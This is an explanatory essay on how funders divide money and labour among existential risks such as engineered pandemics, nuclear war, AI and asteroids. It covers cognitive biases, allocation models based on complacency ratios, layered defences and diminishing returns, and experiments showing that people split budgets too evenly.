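# Biases in dividing effort among existential risks, and how to correct them

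## What is a portfolio of existential-risk work, and when is it biased?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), an early survey of the field by a large American foundation, describes two senses of the term. The narrow sense covers only extinction. The broader one, used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers any event that would greatly diminish what humanity and its descendants achieve. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from a careers-advice charity, uses the broader sense, counting the "lock-in" of a worse future as well as extinction. "Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term, which some writers extend to financial crises.

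People who want to reduce existential risk divide limited money and working hours among many kinds of work. A portfolio is the whole of that division, whether by one funder or by everyone together. It is biased when errors of judgement have shaped it. Calling a portfolio biased is a narrower claim than calling it uneven, and is harder to prove.

### Cause, stage and approach

A project's place in the portfolio depends on its cause (the danger it addresses), its stage (the point in a catastrophe when it takes effect) and its approach (the kind of work it involves). Causes include AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Approaches include technical research, policy, stockpiling and field-building (bringing people and institutions into a subject).

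The stages come from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), which describes humanity's defences as layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the chance that it grows to a scale that might threaten civilisation. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. The paper covers only extinction, so its last layer fits poorly with an existential catastrophe that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship.

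One example is the early detection of new pathogens, for instance by sequencing the genetic material in city sewage. Its cause is pandemics, natural or engineered, and its approach is technical research followed by routine monitoring. Its stage is mainly response, since a detector does not stop anybody from releasing a virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a pandemic from an engineered virus as a "cascading" risk, one that grows through many moderate steps of spread, and an earlier alarm leaves more of those steps to interrupt. In asteroid work, detection is part of prevention, because finding an asteroid on a collision course may give engineers time to deflect it before anything has gone wrong. The boundaries between stages are not sharp, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede, and one activity can help at several stages.

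Cause and stage are separate axes. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, looks at nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks, geomagnetic storms and pandemics. It finds that geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good governance and decentralised systems recur as protective factors across these catastrophes. A grain store, for example, could feed people after a nuclear war or an eruption, so it has no obvious place in a portfolio sorted by cause alone.

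### Who divides the effort

Large foundations, small donors, governments, and researchers together determine the overall portfolio, but nobody sets it as a whole. Researchers allocate labour whenever they choose a topic. In 2014 Open Philanthropy found only a few organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general, with budgets totalling a few million dollars a year. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had about $1.1 million each. More recently, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 1,000 people were working on AI alignment and control (keeping AI systems to human intentions and under human direction), and tens on each of many other risks. When a field is this small, one foundation or a few dozen career changes can alter it.

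Whether a portfolio is biased depends partly on whose it is. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* points out that one person can focus on only one or two areas, while a large group should probably spread out over several. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* contrasts this "portfolio approach" with a "single-player" analysis, which holds everybody else's actions fixed. A donor who gives everything to one neglected cause has a lopsided budget but may improve the combined portfolio.

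### Average and marginal return

The marginal return is the risk reduction that the next unit of money or labour produces. The average return is the risk reduction per unit spent so far. The marginal return tends to be lower because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass childhood immunisation, which is extremely effective but which governments and large foundations already pursue vigorously, so the next donor may find little of it left to fund. A funder who simply gives to the programme with the best record is relying on its average return, although the decision depends on the marginal return.

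Marginal returns are hard to estimate directly, and for that reason funders often break them into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, the present name of Open Philanthropy, created this framework, and 80,000 Hours turned it into arithmetic under slightly different names ("scale" for importance, "solvability" for tractability). Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the fraction of the remaining problem that a doubling of present effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes in. Written as ratios, the three multiply to the quantity a funder wants:

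good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose that solving a problem would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. If 100 people work on it and another 100 would solve 1% of it, the newcomers would together lower the probability by 0.01 percentage points, or 0.0001 each. If 1,000 people already worked on it and doubling that number still solved 1%, each newcomer would achieve a tenth as much. Returns are logarithmic when each doubling produces the same progress, and 80,000 Hours considers this the most likely pattern.

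A problem's score depends on where its borders are drawn. "Combating malaria" scores as more pressing than "global health" simply because it picks out a promising piece of the larger problem, so an analyst can raise a favourite's score by redrawing the borders. Neglectedness is a good sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. And when the scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, 80,000 Hours itself does not believe the gap is that large. *Evaluation frameworks* raises the more basic objection that the framework rates problems rather than the solutions money buys, and that anyone who knows enough to estimate a project's marginal effect directly should do that instead. This seems right, and it means that an excellent project can be worth funding even if its cause has a low score.

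The framework does supply the right quantity to compare, which is the benefit from the last dollar spent on each risk. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* shows that if returns diminish and every risk receives some funding, this benefit is the same for every risk at the best split.

### Four reasons for a lopsided portfolio

According to 80,000 Hours, climate change receives over ten times more investment than engineered pandemics, which it considers far more neglected and potentially more destructive. That gap might be a sign of bias, but it could arise in at least four ways.

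An error of judgement can bias a portfolio. Donors may believe that climate change is the most likely cause of human extinction because floods and fires come easily to mind. 80,000 Hours finds predictions of enormous damage in the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but nothing to suggest that civilisation itself would be destroyed. If donors believe otherwise because vivid examples sway them, and give accordingly, they have a cognitive bias and are making a mistake by their own standards.

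Other donors may accept all of those facts and still want something different. A nuclear war that kills everybody is about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people if only people now alive count, but vastly worse if future generations count too. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* sets out the first view, on which extinction is bad mainly because everyone now living would die. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* argues that ranking existential risks above near-term work and lesser global catastrophes may depend on rejecting that view. Such donors may be wrong about ethics, but no experiment on judgement could show that, and calling their values a bias hides the disagreement.

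People with the same values can also read thin evidence differently. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the literature, finds that extinction from threats outside human control is extremely unlikely, based on fairly robust data, but that human-made threats are far more uncertain. It calls nuclear war and pandemics well worth preventing but leaves unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction. Even specialists on a single cause disagree. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, median ratings of expected harm cluster around "substantial", but the experts disagree sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. The survey did not ask how well any remedy would work, so even full agreement would not have shown how tractable the risks are. Published estimates also come from a skewed sample. Carl Shulman, then at the Future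 of Humanity Institute, told Open Philanthropy that people who think a risk is large are more likely to write about it.

Incentives can lead governments to underspend even when officials see the facts clearly and have no cognitive bias. A government that pays to reduce a global risk receives only a small share of the benefit, and future generations, who would receive most of it, cannot vote. Officials also have something to show for leading a rescue but not for preventing a disaster.

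Incentives can still produce a bias through motivated reasoning. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's account, in which people ask whether the evidence compels them to accept an unwelcome conclusion, but only whether it allows them to accept a welcome one. A researcher whose salary depends on a cause could, without any dishonesty, apply the lenient test to her own field and the strict test to its rivals. The resulting false belief may persist even after she changes employers.

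Spending totals alone don't show which of these explanations is correct, and several may be. Telling them apart requires finding out what the people dividing the money believed, wanted, and stood to gain. The explanations also call for different remedies. A better forecast might settle a dispute over evidence, but it would not change the incentives of an official whose career benefits from visible rescues.

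### Too even and too concentrated

Errors of judgement can make a portfolio either too even or too concentrated. In the experiments reported in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025), participants on average split a budget more evenly than was optimal. A funder who chases the most vivid risk, or copies a respected colleague, can instead spend too much on one risk.

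Advice to diversify more therefore helps some funders and harms others. If a funder splits a budget equally among three causes, but the next dollar would achieve five times as much in one of them as elsewhere, adding a fourth, weak cause makes the allocation worse.

A single budget can also contain both errors. A foundation might divide its grants equally among AI, pandemics and nuclear war but spend every dollar on prevention, so that its budget is spread evenly across causes but concentrated on one stage. Yudkowsky reports a related complaint by the security expert Bruce Schneier, that the American government guarded particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorist attacks and took resources away from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

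### The origin of the subject

This subject starts with Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had drafted the chapter by June 10, 2006, when Hanson (2006) called it excellent in a mailing-list message, *Two draft papers*. A later draft is dated August 31, 2006.

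The chapter takes results from the "heuristics and biases" programme, the experimental study of reproducible errors in human reasoning, and applies them to people who assess global risks. It adds one topic from social psychology, bystander apathy.

| Topic | The error | A result or case in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind | Most people think more English words start with R than have it as their third letter; the reverse is true |
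| Hindsight bias | Finding an outcome predictable once one knows it | Of people who knew that a flood had happened, 57% called a city negligent for taking no precautions; of those who did not know, 76% saw no need for any |
| Black Swans | Overlooking rare events of enormous size | The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost over $500 million in one day in 1998 |
| Conjunction fallacy | Finding a story likelier as it gains detail | Students would pay $17.19 on average for terrorism insurance on one flight, and $7.44 for a whole trip |
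| Confirmation bias | Looking for support and not for refutation | Only 21% of subjects found the rule behind a number sequence; they typically tested examples that fitted their guess |
| Anchoring | Staying too close to an irrelevant starting number | Median guesses of the African share of UN members were 25% after a wheel showed 15, and 45% after it showed 65 |
| Affect heuristic | Letting a general good or bad feeling replace analysis | "Saving 98% of 150 lives" won more support than "saving 150 lives" |
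| Scope neglect | Responding weakly to the size of a problem | People would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000 |
| Overconfidence | Setting ranges of uncertainty too narrow | Of 1,000 true values, 426 fell outside ranges in which subjects had 98% confidence |
| Bystander apathy | Failing to act because others do not | People alone in a room reported smoke 75% of the time; groups of three, 38% |

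Nearly all of the chapter concerns judging how likely or how bad something is, which bears mostly on importance in the framework above. Someone with flawless probabilities could still divide a budget badly by ignoring what others already spend or by splitting it equally out of habit, and the chapter barely discusses these errors.

"Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" touches on allocation in a few places. Yudkowsky suggests that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war started by China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source, although the broader defence is more useful. He also proposes that some people do nothing about existential risk because they are waiting to see whether anybody else reacts. Both are conjectures. He says that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed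 yet, and applying experiments about saving birds or buying flight insurance to a foundation's grants takes considerable extrapolation.

The chapter closes with a caution about accusing others of bias. Yudkowsky wants the critic to refute the factual errors first: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" In a portfolio, the factual error would usually be a wrong estimate of some marginal return. A critic who calls a funder biased should therefore first show which split would have been better, and only then explain why the funder missed it.

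## How should a budget be split if nobody were biased?

The best split depends heavily on how quickly extra money becomes less effective and on whether the funder is one small donor or the whole community.

### Several independent risks

Elga and colleagues solved the problem for a funder who faces several independent risks and wants humanity to survive all of them. Extinction can happen only once, so after one catastrophe has killed everybody, it hardly matters whether another would have, whereas the damage from a flood and an earthquake usually adds up. The funder therefore cares about the chance of surviving every risk, which is the product of the separate survival probabilities because the risks are independent.

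For each risk i, let sᵢ be the baseline survival probability, which is the chance of surviving that risk if the funder spends nothing more on it. Let aᵢ be its addressability, the rise in that chance per unit of money, and let vᵢ be the amount the funder spends on it. The chance of surviving risk i is then sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ. With a total budget T and n risks, the funder chooses the amounts that maximise

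S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

For simplicity, the model assumes that returns are linear, meaning that the last dollar spent on a risk reduces it as much as the first, and that the budget is too small to eliminate any single risk.

Money should go to risks that it can reduce effectively, and also to risks that humanity will probably not survive. Suppose the chance of surviving one catastrophe is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% lifts the chance of surviving both from 1.6% to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% lifts it only to 3.2%. The five-point gain helps more because the two chances are multiplied together, and going from 4% to 9% more than doubles one of them.

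Elga and colleagues show that the funder needs just one number for each risk, the ratio cᵢ = sᵢ/aᵢ, which they call "complacency". It is the amount of money that would have been needed, at the rate aᵢ, to raise the survival probability from zero to its present level. Complacency is high when humanity will probably survive anyway or when money does little to improve the odds.

Some algebra shows why the ratio is enough. The chance of surviving risk i can also be written as aᵢ(cᵢ + vᵢ). The funder can't change the product of the addressabilities aᵢ, so the task is to maximise the product of the terms (cᵢ + vᵢ). These terms always have the same sum, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. The funder should therefore spend on the risk with the lowest ratio until its term equals the next lowest, then raise both together, and so on until the money runs out.

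The resulting rule, for the risks that receive any money, is

vᵢ = T/k* + (mean of the funded risks' ratios − cᵢ)

k* is the number of risks that receive money. To find it, the funder ranks the risks from lowest ratio to highest and includes as many as possible while the formula still gives each a positive amount. T/k* is an even share, and each risk gets more or less than that depending on how far its ratio is below or above the mean. If all the ratios are the same, an even split is exactly right.

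An example with invented figures and a budget of 1 shows the rule at work.

| Risk | s | a | c = s/a | Best amount v | c + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Nuclear war | 0.6 | 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Asteroid | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the funder tried to pay for all three, the formula would give asteroids 1/3 + 4.83 − 10 ≈ −4.83, so asteroids get nothing. The mean ratio of the other two is 2.25, so pandemics get 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and nuclear war gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Their addressabilities are nearly equal, and most of the gap comes from the lower chance of surviving a pandemic. If the baseline for nuclear war were also 0.5, the split would be about 54 to 46.

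| Split (pandemic / nuclear war / asteroid) | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|
| No spending | 27.0% |
| One third each | 36.9% |
| Everything on pandemics | 40.5% |
| Half / half / nothing | 40.5% |
| 0.75 / 0.25 / nothing | 40.8% |

The even split loses almost four percentage points, nearly all of it because a third of the money goes to asteroids. Putting everything on pandemics loses about a third of a point. In this example, at least, funding a poor option because it is on the list loses much more than dividing the money imperfectly between two good ones.

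### When the risks are small

When Elga posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025, a reader named Vasco objected to the numbers. In the paper's example, the three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so humanity starts with a 0.08% chance of surviving them all. Vasco thought the real chance of avoiding near-term extinction was close to 100%, and that the multiplication makes almost no difference at such levels.

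His argument takes a few lines. Let two risks have probabilities r₁ and r₂, and suppose that a funder cuts them by d₁ and d₂. The chance of surviving both then rises by

(1 − r₂)d₁ + (1 − r₁)d₂ + d₁d₂

If neither risk exceeds 10%, both brackets lie between 0.9 and 1. The last term is negligible when spending is modest, so the gain is roughly d₁ + d₂. If reductions add up and returns are linear, the funder should give the whole budget to whichever risk falls most per dollar.

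Elga accepted the point and noted that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord also makes it in an appendix to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. But the baseline still matters. Elga calculated that a given small improvement is worth about 10% more against a risk with 90% baseline survival than against one with 99%, and about 24% more if the lower figure is 80%.

Vasco's conclusion follows without a new formula. Suppose pandemics have s = 0.97 and a = 0.003, and nuclear war has s = 0.99 and a = 0.002. The ratios s/a are about 323 and 495. Under the rule, both risks receive money only if their ratios differ by less than the budget, which is 1, so everything goes to pandemics, which have the lower ratio. This raises the overall chance of survival by 0.297 percentage points, compared with 0.246 for an even split and 0.194 for spending everything on nuclear war.

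With risks this small, a mixture is almost never best in the model. If only the addressability of nuclear war varies, the whole budget goes to pandemics when it is below about 0.00305 and to nuclear war when it is above about 0.00307. Nobody can estimate addressability to within 1%, as a funder would have to do to know that a mixture was best.

How far the objection holds depends on the size of the risks. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Ord puts the chance that humanity loses its long-term future this century at 1 in 6. Even if one cause accounted for all of that risk, its baseline survival probability would be 83%, and multiplying the survival probabilities would make progress against it at most 20% more valuable than the same progress elsewhere. Estimates of what a dollar achieves are much less precise than that. For somebody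 who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, progress against it could be up to 100% more valuable, and ignoring that difference would be a real mistake.

With figures like Ord's, Elga and colleagues' model gives a funder little reason to spread money across risks. Any good case for spreading it has to come from diminishing returns, which they left out to keep the solution simple. They say that assuming linear returns is unrealistic in most situations, and that a more complicated version of the mathematics could avoid this assumption.

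### Three layers of defence against one risk

A funder who has chosen a risk still has to choose a stage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat extinction from a given risk as a sequence of three failures. Let q be the probability that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins. Let g be the probability that it then becomes global because the response fails, and let e be the probability that a global catastrophe goes on to kill everybody. (They write c for q.) The probability of extinction from that risk is

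p = q × g × e

The most worrying risks are those with a fair chance of getting through all three layers. They aren't necessarily the best ones to spend money on, since a severe risk may be very hard to reduce.

Within a single risk, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing relative rather than absolute reductions. If q = 0.2, g = 0.5 and e = 0.1, then p is 1%.

| Layer | Chance that it fails | p if that chance halves | p if that chance falls by 0.05 |
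|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| Response | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Resilience | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the risk of extinction. Cutting a probability by five percentage points removes half of the risk at the resilience layer, a quarter at the prevention layer and only a tenth at the response layer. It is therefore better to compare projects by how many times the money could halve each probability than by percentage points, which would make these three cuts look equal.

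A probability close to 1 is often hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe is global almost at once, so g is near 1 and a response can do little to lower it. Instead of funding a response, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would fund finding and deflecting asteroids, which lowers q, and securing food production, which lowers e.

Multiplication has opposite effects in the two models. Humanity has to survive every risk, so progress on one makes progress on the others more valuable. But a single risk is stopped if any one layer holds, so strengthening one layer makes the others less valuable in absolute terms. For example, halving e removes 0.5 percentage points of extinction risk when q is 0.2, but only 0.25 when q is 0.1. If each dollar cut a layer's chance of failure by the same number of percentage points, it would be best to spend everything on one layer, because each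 further cut would be a larger fraction of the remaining chance.

The case for funding all three layers therefore depends on diminishing returns. Suppose, using invented prices, that the first halving costs $10 million for resilience, $15 million for prevention and $25 million for response, and that each later halving of the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. A funder with $10 million should spend it on resilience. A funder with $25 million should also buy the first halving for prevention. The next $20 million should go to a second halving for resilience. A funder should pay for response as well only if it has $70 million, and the four halvings together would cut p from 1% to about 0.06%.

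Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that defence in depth tends to be best only when total spending is fairly large. Their main advice, to split the budget among all the layers, therefore suits a government or the whole field better than a foundation with $10 million to give. The advice is also only about extinction. Prevention and good response save lives in the far more common disasters that would not kill everybody, so people who value those lives for their own sake have reason to spend more on the earlier layers.

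### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns matter just as much for the split between causes. Cotton-Barratt, writing alone for the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the expected benefit of work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly logarithmically, by the same amount for each doubling of spending. For example, a problem might take anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion to solve. If the possible costs are spread evenly across those orders of magnitude, going from $1 million to $2 million is about as likely to solve it as going from $100 million to $200 million.

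Suppose that spending xᵢ on option i brings a benefit of wᵢ ln(xᵢ), where the weight wᵢ measures how much each doubling of spending is worth. The next dollar spent on option i then adds wᵢ/xᵢ. The best split makes this amount equal across the options, so spending should be proportional to the weights. For example, with weights of 6 for pandemics, 3 for nuclear war and 1 for asteroids, the best split of $100 million is $60 million, $30 million and $10 million.

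Splitting the same $100 million evenly would achieve about as much as splitting $82 million in the right proportions. The loss is substantial but not ruinous, because when returns are logarithmic, wrong proportions do fairly limited damage as long as no option gets almost nothing.

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls a version of this rule the Principle of Proportionality: if a set of risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable, the ideal world portfolio funds each risk in proportion to its share of the total risk. *A Critique of The Precipice*, a forum post written by participants in a programme that trains people to criticise influential work, objects that Ord offers no proof. It traces the principle to an article by Cotton-Barratt, where it was only a conjecture.

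The critics are right that the proof is missing, but there is one for small risks if returns are logarithmic. If doubling the spending on any risk removes the same fraction of it, the value of each doubling is proportional to the size of the risk. The weights, and therefore the best shares, are then proportional to the risks. The split can be extremely uneven. With the critics' illustrative figures of 1 in 6 for AI and 1 in 100,000 for asteroids, only about $60,000 of a $1 billion budget for the two would go to asteroids.

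Their complaint about tractability is more serious. Ord devotes much of the book to how large the risks are and hardly any to how well they respond to effort, though he agrees that both matter. The critics suggest that AI risk may be harder to reduce than biological risk, since nobody had a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, whereas the remaining obstacles in biosecurity were mostly engineering and policy problems. Whether or not that comparison is right, a difference in tractability changes the weights. If a doubling removed only half as large a fraction of the pandemic risk as expected, the weight for pandemics would fall from 6 to 3, and the split would move from 60/30/10 to about 43/43/14.

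The logarithmic formula wrongly gives every option some money, however weak the option, because ln(x) falls without limit as x approaches zero. Replacing it with wᵢ ln(bᵢ + xᵢ), where bᵢ is a head start such as money that others have already spent, allows weak options to receive nothing. Elga and colleagues' rule has this form, since the logarithm of overall survival is a constant plus the sum of the terms ln(cᵢ + vᵢ). Complacency, cᵢ, corresponds to the head start, and every risk has the same weight. The rule therefore treats a risk that humanity will probably survive like one on which others have already spent a lot.

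### The small donor and the whole community

A 60/30/10 split is the right target for everyone's money combined, but one person usually shouldn't divide a gift that way. Ord advises individuals and groups to use their own resources to move the world's portfolio towards the ideal one, and even his critics call this approach solid.

Suppose the world already spends $100 million on the three risks: $52 million on pandemics, $46 million on nuclear war and $2 million on asteroids. Nuclear war has more than its share, while pandemics and asteroids are each $8 million short. The asteroid shortfall is more urgent because the marginal return there is 1/2, compared with 6/52, or about 0.12, for pandemics. Asteroid work has only a fifth of its proper share, while pandemic work has 87%. The donor should therefore look for the option that is furthest below its share in proportion, rather than in dollars.

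A donor with $100,000 should give all of it to asteroid work. That would bring asteroid funding to $2.1 million, and the next dollar would still do by far the most good there, so no part of the gift would do more good elsewhere. Splitting the gift 60/30/10 would achieve less than a third as much.

The advice changes for a donor with enough money to use up the opportunity. In this example, the marginal return on asteroids falls to that on pandemics after about $6.7 million, so a donor with more than that should divide the rest. The advice also depends on what other donors do. If a hundred donors with $100,000 each saw the same gap and filled it independently, asteroids would end up with $12 million, which is more than their share. Donors who act together, or who can see one another's plans, can stop once asteroids have their share.

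Commenters on a forum post by the blogger titotal drew a similar distinction. One observed that spreading effort has no advantage in expectation if the thousandth person to join a cause contributes as much as the first, but does have one if later people contribute less. Another replied that diminishing returns matter for a movement and not for one decision-maker. This is true of a person choosing a career, but doubtful for a foundation that supplies much of a small field's income, because its own spending can lower the returns on further spending.

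### Interactions, uncertainty and learning

All of these formulas treat the risks as separate, but real risks often aren't. Suppose two risks each have a 50% chance of happening. If they are independent, humanity has a 25% chance of surviving both. If they would happen in exactly the same circumstances, say after a breakdown of international cooperation, the chance is 50%, and eliminating only one would save nobody, because the other would still happen. Measures against different risks can also help or hinder each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment but also hinder terrorists.

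Some of the most useful work may address risk factors rather than any single risk on the list. A risk factor is a condition that weakens humanity's defences without itself threatening extinction. Regional wars, for example, make it harder for countries to cooperate against other threats. A smaller disaster can also weaken defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision at an airport that was congested because a terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted flights to it. They regard it as an open question whether the next dollar does more good against one specific risk, a cluster of risks or the underlying factors.

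Very large projects also interact through their cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two catastrophes, each of which will halve future consumption unless society prevents it. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. Society would give up 40% to prevent one of them, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by itself. Yet the best policy is to prevent exactly one. A society that has already given up 40% of its consumption would give up at most 33% of the remainder to prevent the other catastrophe, which is less than the 35% cost. With three catastrophes, the best policy can even be to prevent the two lesser ones and accept the worst.

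The catastrophes that Martin and Pindyck model reduce consumption and can happen repeatedly, so their results do not carry over directly to extinction. They also find that the ordinary cost-benefit test works well for a few projects that are small relative to the economy. Nearly everything existential-risk funders do now fits that description, so the paper's other results matter more for a government considering a very large programme.

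A funder who cares only about the expected outcome can handle uncertainty about a risk's weight by using the average. If the weight for pandemics is equally likely to be 2 or 10, the best split is the one for a weight of 6. Similarly, if only one of two projects will turn out to matter, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the funder should divide the money 80 to 20 under logarithmic returns.

Some people argue that uncertainty is in itself a reason to spread money. A commenter on titotal's post argued that a funder who backs only the apparently largest risk has probably picked the one with the largest error and neglected the risk that is really the largest. Another replied that if the errors are all of the same kind and average out to zero, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, however inflated the estimate. That reply is correct for linear returns, but it doesn't hold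 when some estimates are much less reliable than others, because a careful funder would discount those more heavily, which may change the ranking. The funder's rule may also affect the estimates themselves. If applicants know that the option with the highest score gets the whole budget, they have more to gain from giving the funder biased figures. Spreading money over several good options reduces that gain.

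These formulas also leave out timing. If a catastrophe could come in five years or in thirty, less work will have been done by the earlier date. With diminishing returns, an extra year of work does more good in the early scenario, so a funder should give that scenario somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify.

The formulas also describe a single decision, but a real funder can learn and decide again. Suppose that nuclear work has a weight of 5 and that pandemic work has a weight of either 9 or 1, with equal probability. Without more information, an even split is best. A funder who knew the true weight would give pandemics 64% in the first case and 17% in the second, and it would be worth spending up to almost 10% of the budget to find out which case is true. *A Critique of The Precipice* calls for explicit calculations of this kind and asks how Ord concluded that writing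 his book would do more good than working on one of the risks directly. Part of the answer must be that information is useful to every later funder as well as to the person who pays for it. For the same reason, a small grant to an untested approach can be worth making even when its direct effect is likely to be poor.

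## Do people divide a budget well when given the numbers?

Real funders don't know a risk's exact probability or how much a dollar would change it, so a poor split may only reflect poor information. Elga and colleagues ruled out that explanation by giving people exact figures for three imaginary disasters. They then compared the splits people chose with the best ones.

### The experiments

Each participant played the executive director of an organisation working to reduce existential risk, with a hypothetical $100 million to divide. For each disaster, they saw its probability and how far spending the whole budget on it would lower that probability. As in the previous section's model, the disasters were independent, returns were linear and the goal was to survive all of them.

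To create the 120 tasks, the researchers started with a grid of 120 possible best splits, then drew random survival probabilities and addressabilities between 1% and 99% until every split had a matching task. Each participant did six of these tasks, plus a catch trial that screened out people who weren't paying attention or hadn't understood.

Experiment 1, in November 2023, recruited 1,199 Americans through Prolific, an online research platform, and 783 of them finished and passed the catch trial. Experiment 2, in January 2024, gave new participants the same tasks with two new wordings. The first described how far money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, and 797 of the 1,201 people recruited for it passed. The second also gave the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, and only 492 of 1,203 passed.

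### Too even, and too little for the worst odds

Elga and colleagues measured how evenly people spread the money with entropy. For shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ it is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

On average, participants divided the budget more evenly than the best splits did. Entropy measures how even a split is, from 0 if one disaster gets everything to about 1.10 if each of the three gets a third. The participants' splits had a mean entropy of 1.03, about the same as a 50/30/20 split. The best splits had a mean of 0.83, about the same as a 66/26/8 split.

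Two things weaken this comparison. First, the 0.83 figure depends on the grid the researchers chose, and the habit of splitting evenly would have looked better on tasks whose best splits were more even. Second, Elga and colleagues describe the mean allocations as even, and averaging can create evenness. If half the participants gave everything to one disaster and half gave everything to another, the mean would be 50/50 even though nobody had split their budget.

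The stronger evidence concerns which disasters got the money. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the answers. Each disaster gets a score

wᵢ = −βₛ × (sᵢ / sum of all s) + βₐ × (aᵢ / sum of all a)

and a share of the budget proportional to e raised to that score. The weight βₛ measures how strongly people move money away from disasters that humanity will probably survive. The weight βₐ measures how strongly they move it towards disasters that money can reduce. If both weights are zero, the split is even. The researchers fitted the same formula to the best splits for comparison.

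| Splits | Weight on baseline survival | Weight on addressability | Correlation with the best splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best splits | 3.63 | 2.98 | – |
| Experiment 1 | 0.97 | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Experiment 2, chance of avoiding disaster | 0.34 | 2.94 | 0.52 |
| Experiment 2, with multiplying factor | 0.40 | 3.31 | 0.52 |

In Experiment 1, people gave addressability about 80% of the weight it should have had, but baseline survival only about 27%. Carelessness alone can't explain this difference, because it would pull both weights towards zero. People also weren't adding the survival probabilities instead of multiplying them. That would have led them to give everything to the most addressable disaster, and their answers did not fit that pattern.

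To see how much harm the error does, suppose that spending the whole budget on any one of three disasters would raise the chance of surviving that disaster by 30 percentage points.

| Disaster | Baseline survival | Best share | Share predicted by the Experiment 1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 83% | 41% |
| B | 30% | 17% | 34% |
| C | 60% | 0% | 25% |

The best split gives a 7.4% chance of surviving all three disasters, the predicted split 6.0% and an even split 5.6%. People who behave as the weights predict notice that disaster A is the worst but give it about half the budget it should get.

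The new wordings in Experiment 2 didn't help. Elga and colleagues report no significant difference between the versions, but their comparison of mean allocations couldn't have found one. The three shares in a task always add up to 100%, so they average one third in every version, and the t-statistic was exactly 0.00. The correlations between mean allocations in the three versions are more informative. They ranged from 0.83 to 0.90, so people answered in broadly similar ways. Allocations in both new versions were further from the best splits than those in the original.

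The multiplying factor should have made the task much easier. With the budget counted as 1, it equals 1 + 1/c, where c is the "complacency" ratio that determines the best split. The factors in the example are 4, 2 and 1.5, which put the disasters in the right order. But 59% of recruits in this version failed the catch trial, compared with about a third in each of the others, so many of them probably found the number confusing. Those who passed did no better than people who weren't shown it. This suggests that adding a statistic may not be enough to fix the problem, though it doesn't show what a funder who had learned to use the ratio would do.

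### How far the result carries over

Participants earned a flat $3 no matter how well they answered. They were also members of the public, and Elga and colleagues recommend repeating the study with policymakers before drawing stronger conclusions about how societies should decide.

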